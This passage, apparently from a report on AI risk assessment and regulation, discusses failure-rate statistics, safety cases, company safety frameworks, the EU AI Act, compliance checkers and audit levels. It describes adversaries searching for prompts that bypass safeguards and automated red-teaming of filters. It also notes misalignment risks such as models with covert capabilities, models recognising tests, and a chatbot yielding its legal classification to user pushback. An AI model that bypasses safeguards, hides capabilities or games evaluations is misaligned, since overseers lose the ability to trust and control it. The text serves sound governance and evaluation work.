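Suppose testers play the fraudster 300 times and the assistant refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. A rate of 1% would mean 15 stolen refunds, which is over the supplier's limit. The supplier needs about 450 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.67%. A single failure in 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

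The same result is much less reassuring for a model with very many users. If people make a million requests of the relevant kind, a bound of 1% allows up to about 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent trials without a failure. One program could perhaps write that many requests and another could grade the answers, but if the grader missed half of all failures, the real bound would be two in a million. If the requests are for help making a biological weapon, even one failure might be too many.

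Testers can also overestimate how many trials they have. Suppose they write their 300 prompts by filling in ten templates with different names and amounts, and the assistant reacts the same way to every version of a template. They then have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The assumption of independence fails against an adversary, because a fraudster, unlike an ordinary customer, chooses his words to make the assistant fail. If one wording in 1,000 works, a fraudster who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 95% chance of finding one. He can then reuse it and sell it to others. The average failure rate over all wordings is still 0.1%, but his own success rate may be close to 100%. He also decides how many attempts to make, so the estimate of 3,000 a year may soon be too low once others hear about it.

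Khlaaf explains that electronic parts wear out or break at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail and calculate how reliable a device will be. Software fails because of design flaws, and the same conditions tend to bring out the same flaw. A model's failure rate in a test of ordinary requests therefore applies only to similar requests, not to whatever an attacker types.

Testers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe such a goal for the filters that guard its models against requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company had been paying outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and wanted an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders combined. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties held between April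 and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. This test is more relevant than a count of refusals for judging how well the filters resist a determined attacker, though the company set the goal and judged the result itself.

### Residual risk and the safety case

The supplier could also change the system so that less depends on the assistant. If the software requires a code from the customer's phone before it changes an account, a fraudster also needs that code. If fraudsters got the code in one attempt in 200, they would steal between seven and eight refunds a year (3,000 × 0.5% × 50%), even if the assistant agreed to every request. The supplier would then no longer need to know how persuadable its assistant is, at least for this hazard.

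Khlaaf wants assessors to recalculate the risk after each such measure, because the remaining steps of the path then matter more. If fraudsters learned to trick customers into reading out their codes and succeeded in 5% of attempts, the number of stolen refunds would rise to 75, so the supplier would need to watch for this after release. Being under the threshold may also not be enough, because Khlaaf's aim is to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law. If waiting two days before paying into a new account costs almost nothing and would stop half of the thefts, the supplier should probably do it even if it is already under the threshold.

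The developer can then set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The supplier's main claim would be that fraudsters will steal no more than ten refunds a year through the assistant. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that the software never changes an account without a code and that staff would notice a rise in stolen codes within a week. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as software tests or fraud records, so that a critic can point to the claim she doubts.

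Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three kinds of argument in safety cases for the most capable models. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The phone code is part of an argument from safeguards. An argument from inability is simpler, but it becomes harder to make as models improve.

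Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The chapter's argument rests on eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the harm expected from known and unknown misalignment, and the seventh is that the analysis of threats is sufficient. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR questioned the method of one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

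A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the safety case that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced for the aircraft in the years before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

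The aircraft had flown for some 30 years, so the people responsible assumed it was safe and saw their task as documenting that. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, endorsed the work when it shouldn't have. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful analysis would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft can understand, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

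The Nimrod had a hazard list, a safety case and an outside reviewer, everything a standard could easily require. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it announces a release date before its staff start writing the argument for release.

### Missed hazards and guessed probabilities

A risk analysis can't deal with a hazard that nobody thought of. Khlaaf acknowledges that teams commonly struggle to find every hazard, and besides her five headings she recommends including engineers, lawyers and policy specialists. Developers can also use red-teaming, or look for new kinds of harm after release. These measures help, but no one can know how many hazards remain. Fixed lists are no better, since the popular benchmarks give little coverage to some of the gravest risks. A risk analyst can also add a new hazard the day it is identified, while a committee may take years to add it to a fixed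 list.

Estimating the probabilities is a more serious problem. Khlaaf's framework does not cover how to do it, and she describes it as an unsolved problem for AI because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If a path to harm has four steps and each estimate could be a third of the true value, the result could be 1/81 of the true value (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). A figure such as "15 stolen refunds a year" therefore looks more exact than the guesses behind it.

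Defenders of risk analysis can reply that people who avoid numbers still make guesses, only without showing them. If a guess is explicit, others can replace it with a better one. Sometimes the decision does not even depend on the guess. With the phone code, for example, the supplier stays under its limit whether the assistant agrees to 1% of fraudulent requests or all of them. This reply is convincing for fraud, where a supplier has records of past cases, but much weaker for catastrophes that have never happened, because nobody can check the estimates against experience.

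### Standards without common metrics

Two careful teams can analyse similar systems and produce results that nobody can compare. A standard may make this worse if it leaves every important choice to the organisation. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), the law professor Choi makes this criticism of NIST's risk frameworks for cybersecurity, software development and AI. He thinks they aren't standards in the usual sense, because they don't make practice more uniform.

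Choi examines one item in the cybersecurity framework, which advises organisations to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For details, the framework refers readers to a longer NIST catalogue, which recommends monitoring systems at an "organization-defined" frequency and repairing flaws within "organization-defined" response times. One company could allow itself two days and another two years, and both could say they follow the framework. NIST also describes four tiers of readiness, but organisations in one tier aren't measurably safer than those in another. Even so, Ohio protects businesses from some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised framework such as this one.

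In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST similarly asks organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, and leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Choi argues that an organisation can adopt the framework mainly by writing documents to justify what it already does.

Choi considers several explanations. NIST may want to avoid holding back a new technology, and since the 1990s federal policy has favoured standards from private bodies. NIST may also know that it can't fulfil the task it was given. Choi gives particular weight to NIST's experience in the 1970s and 1980s, when it succeeded with narrow standards, such as those for data formats and encryption, but failed to standardise software development. Projects differed too much, and experts didn't agree on the best methods. On software testing, NIST could recommend little more than that each vendor write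 its own plan.

This history suggests that a standard for AI risk analysis may not produce comparable results by itself. A regulator could still make some comparison possible by requiring the electricity supplier to publish its limit of ten stolen refunds a year, the estimates behind it and the result of its 450 trials. If a rival published a limit of 50 and tested its assistant only 90 times, customers could see that it accepted more risk, even though the two companies had analysed different hazards. Choi sees promise in the common test data, benchmarks and testing methods that NIST has said it wants to develop for AI.

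### Twelve safety frameworks graded with a list

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared how AI developers manage risk. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. The researchers wrote 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each one. A score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100% means that it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

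Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Highest score of any company | Score with every peer's best practice |
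|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The part that should decide what result is acceptable is the weakest, judging by the last two columns. No company stated what combination of severity and probability it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for risks they hadn't already identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

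The method is a checklist, since each criterion lists elements that the framework should contain. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set it too high for any dangerous model to reach. Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, at 74%, partly because it wrote almost three pages of details such as its encryption standards. A company with better security and a shorter document would have scored lower. The researchers looked only at the frameworks, so they also couldn't tell whether companies keep their promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised.

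Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it covers more than the written frameworks. Still, without a common list, the researchers would have struggled to show that gaps such as the missing probabilities run through the whole industry. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. The list is useful for finding what companies have left out of their frameworks, but a high score would be poor evidence that a company's models are safe.

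### When the developer sets its own threshold

The supplier chose its own limit of ten stolen refunds, and if the assistant failed the test it could change the limit to 20. AI developers can also change their own limits, and the risks are much larger. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Google DeepMind gave doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024 as an example of what would meet one of its thresholds. In the next version this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standard.

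Anthropic made a more far-reaching change when it dropped its promise to pause the development of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

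The argument has some force, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the total risk may barely fall, and the careful developer loses influence over the technology. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop. Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses in other frameworks, under which developers measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Under such clauses, a company that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

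Anthropic hadn't broken a binding contract. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The author admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Anyone who relied on that impression overestimated how much assurance a voluntary threshold provides.

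Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise to pause with published goals, regular risk reports and reviews by outsiders. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Among the critics, Nathan Calvin objected that the company had given up its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is under control. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, and its August risk report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The updated thresholds may well be better, and the company records its changes in public. But a reader who wants to know whether a model passed has to check which version of the threshold applied, much as a buyer has to check the version of a Protection Profile. Anthropic decides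 for itself when to revise its thresholds, whereas ND iTC, not the router's manufacturer alone, decides when to revise the profile.

A developer that has kept its discretion can also use it to be more careful. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic later postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also called for a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing and let regulators block a model, even for use inside the company, if they found the risk unacceptable. Under such a law, Anthropic could still propose a threshold, but it would no longer make the final decision on whether its model had met it.

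## How AI laws and proposed standards combine lists with risk analysis

A law of the kind Amodei wants would have to set some requirements for every developer and leave others to an analysis of each model. The EU has written the most detailed rules of this kind, while American law leaves more to developers. Researchers have also proposed standards for auditing AI companies and for testing safeguards against biological misuse. Both proposals would standardise how evaluators report their findings but let the thoroughness of the work vary with the risk.

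### Tiers and risk analysis in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act starts by sorting AI into four risk tiers, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and safety components of medical devices. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and most other AI falls into the minimal-risk tier.

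A system's tier depends largely on what its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it for. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises draft European Commission guidelines, a system outside the Act's list of sensitive uses isn't high-risk under that list. A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by having a human review the output or by splitting a system into smaller ones.

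The Act would probably treat the imaginary electricity supplier's assistant as a chatbot. The supplier would then have to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but would not have to analyse what could happen to a customer on a ventilator. If the supplier also used the assistant to assess customers' creditworthiness for a payment plan, it would probably become a high-risk system, even though the dangers to ventilator users and from refund fraud would be the same as before.

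Article 9 of the Act requires a risk analysis for high-risk systems. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The analysis must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The provider must also set metrics and thresholds before testing. The residual risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit.

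Other articles add a fixed list of topics that every provider of a high-risk system must address, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers rely largely on their risk analysis to decide how much to do about each topic. Two companies that sell recruitment software must therefore cover the same topics, but they could measure accuracy differently and accept different error rates. An employer could compare their results only if a more detailed standard specified the metrics.

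### The missing standards

The EU planned to provide that detail through harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A provider may use other methods, but it then loses this presumption and has to justify them itself.

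In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). To speed up the work, they decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if members had already approved it at an earlier stage. Any comments from that stage would be left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

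The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, on quality management. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, so following the standard doesn't by itself show how well a particular system behaves. The other standards the Commission requested are still in development.

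One of them, the draft standard prEN 18228, covers risk management. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, providers following it identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. DIN, the German standards body, notes that the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Choi's objection to NIST's frameworks applies here too, since a strict provider and a lax one could both follow the standard. The omission is understandable, because a standard for every kind of high-risk system can't easily set one limit for both recruitment software and medical devices. DIN (2026) took public comments on the draft until 11 November.

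The committee behind these drafts also plans a document titled "Check List for AI Risks Management", according to a project list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. It would be a technical report, which normally gives guidance without binding requirements. A list of common hazards could help inexperienced providers, as long as they don't treat it as complete.

Anderson argued that vendors had captured the collaborative profiles in Common Criteria. Outsiders can judge whether something similar is happening with AI standards only if they can see who writes the drafts. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

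Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so providers must comply even if the standards are late again. A system put on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new duties until its provider significantly changes the design. A company that releases recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without an Article 9 analysis.

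### Who checks a high-risk system

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses assess their own compliance through a process called internal control. They examine their quality procedures and technical documentation and declare that the system conforms. Systems for biometric identification can require an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised for this work. If the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, it may choose internal control instead, so the standards can also affect who checks a system.

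AI in regulated products generally follows the product's existing assessment procedure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that if product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product using harmonised standards, adding a high-risk AI system doesn't by itself require an outside assessment.

A provider that uses internal control can release a system without the laboratory examination and official review that a manufacturer needs under Common Criteria. Authorities can investigate later, but by then a system with a weak risk analysis may already have caused harm. Internal control is faster and cheaper, and it avoids the problem of laboratories wanting to please manufacturers.

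### Automated compliance checkers

Companies without lawyers can use online tools meant to work out their duties under the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and a store for custom versions of ChatGPT and found 45 such tools. Their paper, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, covers 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular and up to date with the final law. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as documentation or benchmark results. The Commission runs one of the questionnaires.

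The researchers invented six cases, one for each main branch of the law. The cases included software that recognises workers' emotions (banned), software that ranks job applicants (high-risk) and a spam filter (minimal risk). The researchers entered each case into all eight questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed duties. Only five explained the legal basis, and only four stated whether the user was a provider or a deployer (a company that uses a system in its work). Providers and deployers have different duties. For example, a company that only uses recruitment software can't write the technical documentation for the software's design.

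On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word or phrase that made the statement uncertain or conditional, compared with 13% to 23% in texts linguists had used to study such language, although Tao and colleagues warn that those texts serve other purposes. Some caution is also appropriate, because the legal answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. But the reports often didn't explain which fact was missing and how it would change the answer. They also gave little practical advice. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 didn't tell the user what steps to take.

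The study's examples show inconsistent results, though the researchers didn't calculate how often the tools agree or establish a definitive legal answer for every result. One chatbot classified a system as banned when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. A chatbot also changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user could presumably push a chatbot towards a wrong answer too. One questionnaire treated real-time biometric identification as banned without asking whether the police would use it in public places, while another included these conditions in its question.

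The tools also differ in which parts of the Act they cover.

| Subject in the AI Act | Tools that cover it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | 3 |

A short questionnaire can sort a system into a tier, but checking risk management requires evidence about data, tests and working practices. None of the tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before giving a result. Tao and colleagues recommend using them only for initial orientation. A company that stops once it knows its tier would not have done the analysis that the tier requires.

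### Models under the Code of Practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from AI systems with a particular use. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models have to deal with risks of harm on a large scale. These include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, models that escape human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The law imposes this duty, but it can't specify tests for each of these risks that would suit every future model.

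Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to meet their duties. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess the listed risks and arrange evaluations, but they have considerable freedom in choosing tests and thresholds. The Commission hasn't asked for harmonised standards for these models and presents the Code as a comparable tool. But the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, so signing the Code offers less legal protection.

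Some parts of the Code are already becoming more like a checklist. One commitment requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a detailed checklist. A checklist suits this commitment because an inspector can easily find out whether somebody holds each responsibility, though it is harder to find out whether that person could stop a profitable release.

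The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received this set, and the public can't compare their answers, though the AI Office may be able to.

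Stelling and colleagues found that several safety frameworks let developers judge a model's risk against what competitors have already released. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office considers such clauses permissible only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. If the office enforces this view, signatories would find it harder to lower their standards merely because a rival had done so. The article also reports that providers can use data on how people use a model after release in their risk assessments. Such data might reveal hazards that nobody anticipated.

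### What counts as appropriate access for evaluators

The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to receive "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. It describes appropriate access as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't specify what these terms mean in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make them more concrete.

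At the first level (AL1), evaluators get black-box access and minimal information about the model. They can ask it questions and read its answers but can't look inside it. At the second (AL2), they get grey-box access to some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and more information about how the developer built and tested it. At the third (AL3), they get white-box access, so they can examine everything inside the model and train it further. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels correspond to the Code's three terms, but the AI Office hasn't endorsed this interpretation as a definition.

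If a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack in every test, an evaluator who can only ask questions may not know whether it lacks the skill or is only refusing. The evaluator can get a clearer answer by training the model not to refuse, or by testing a version without refusals if the developer provides one. More time also helps, because evaluators can repair faulty tests and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

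Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might pass on what they learn. Staff also have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

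One proposal would give evaluators AL1 access for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant increases in capability, and AL3 for much larger increases or when the decision to release depends on the results. This would combine a fixed list of access levels with an analysis of each model. But someone has to estimate the model's capability before choosing the level, and at that stage often only the developer has tested it. A developer that underestimates its model could therefore give evaluators too little access to discover the mistake.

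The meaning of these terms also changes with industry practice. If "best practice" means whatever careful companies currently do, evaluators will get better access as those companies improve, but may get worse access if they all become less generous. The AI Office held a workshop on who should qualify as an independent evaluator, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the Commission's *Call for participants*. Neither initiative sets a binding definition of appropriate access.

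### American laws and the question of adequacy

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves metrics and thresholds to each organisation, as Choi complained. It is also voluntary, and nobody has to check how an organisation applies it. Singapore's Starter Kit is clearer about the order of work. Developers identify an application's risks before choosing tests. Two developers who identify the same risk could at least use the same test for it.

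California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says these laws require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't require enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claimed in the summer of 2026 that no law "requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks" of developing such models. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, more cautiously says that the state laws "do not guarantee" adequate frameworks.

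The criticism seems right for California. Its law requires large developers to publish a framework covering certain subjects and to follow it. A developer could meet both requirements with a framework whose threshold tolerates a high risk. ARI describes the laws in New York and Illinois in the same way, but its blueprint doesn't examine their provisions one by one, so it is weaker evidence about those states.

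The earlier claim is too strong as a statement about every law in the world. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". American companies that offer such models in Europe have to comply. The Act doesn't define how much mitigation is enough, and the AI Office has only just begun to enforce it. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't affect the claim.

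The US government has also intervened without a published standard. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. According to the August blueprint, the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. A government that can block a release has more power than most certification bodies, but if it doesn't publish its criteria, developers don't know what to test for and outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally.

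ARI proposes a federal law for developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These developers' frameworks would have to cover five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy. Developers would choose tests and thresholds for each area and explain why their tests are sufficient. A regulator would set minimum standards and update them regularly, but could never reduce the margin of safety.

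The blueprint separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A compliance check would establish whether the electricity supplier ran its 450 trials and stayed under its limit of ten stolen refunds a year. An adequacy check would assess whether ten is an acceptable limit. Private organisations could eventually carry out compliance checks, but the government would always judge adequacy.

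ARI's plan also tries to keep evaluators from depending on the companies they examine. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and each private verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Outside assessment can lack rigor, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, has also warned about badly designed third-party assessment. ARI's plan would address several of Anderson's criticisms of Common Criteria, but it depends on a regulator with enough money and skilled staff.

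### Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit was, which buyers and regulators need to know when they read the report. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check a company's claims about each risk and compare its practices with its policies, the law and good industry practice.

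| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and limited internal information | Hidden systems, and differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety cases, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
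| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any system, process or decision in the company | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus physical inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, compare its decisions with its written rules and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they monitor the company continuously and can follow major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits and inspect the hardware.

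Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given investment in common methods and the protection of trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

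AALs resemble the Evaluation Assurance Levels in Common Criteria because both grade the depth of scrutiny rather than safety. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertised only its level could therefore mislead readers, just as a firewall vendor could by presenting EAL4 as a measure of security. Readers would also have to check each audit's scope, because one AAL-2 audit might concentrate on biological misuse and another on information security, and their conclusions wouldn't be comparable.

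An EAL applies to one version of a product and the claims in its Security Target. AALs also cover the company, especially from AAL-2 upwards, because an audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the overall risk. For example, auditors might approve a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions, or test a filter that the company loosens a week later. Evaluators under Common Criteria face similar problems with narrow boundaries and changed configurations, but an EAL certificate largely leaves the buyer to deal with them.

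Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases when they happen, and use software to monitor daily operation for changes. This would suit AI products better than a certificate for a fixed version, but companies would have to give outsiders lasting access, and somebody would have to decide which changes are important enough to invalidate an audit.

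Auditors would follow a standardised process and report format but choose their own methods and adjust the scope as they learn more. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the proposal calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, companies could not fund their own audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from a market for audits. The cost is also a reason for caution, because few products reached the upper classes of the Orange Book.

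### A common standard for biological safeguards

AALs could show how carefully auditors examined a safeguard, but not whether it works better than another company's. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for addressing this narrower problem.

The first two would standardize much of the measurement. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, how easily people can bypass them, and how well the model performs after a bypass.

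These figures need to appear together. Suppose one company's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests but also blocks 20% of harmless questions about biology, and an expert can bypass it in ten minutes. Another company's filter blocks 97% of dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless questions, and an expert needs 40 hours to bypass it. The second may well be the better safeguard, although the first looks better if readers see only the share of dangerous requests blocked. A method of bypassing a filter may also make the model's answers less accurate, so the model's performance after the bypass matters too.

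The third recommendation is to report on each major form of deployment. A developer may offer the same model to the public with strict filters and to business customers with weaker ones, so a checklist that required only one test per model could give a misleading result.

Under the next recommendation, a developer would specify in advance how its safeguards become stricter as a model gives more help with biological weapons, even if the model stays in the same capability tier. Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time without AI, 20% of the time with one model and 60% of the time with another. If a developer's threshold is any increase of at least five percentage points, both models cross it, but under GovAI's approach the second would need stronger safeguards. A further recommendation is that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when they learn something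 new, such as a better way to bypass a filter.

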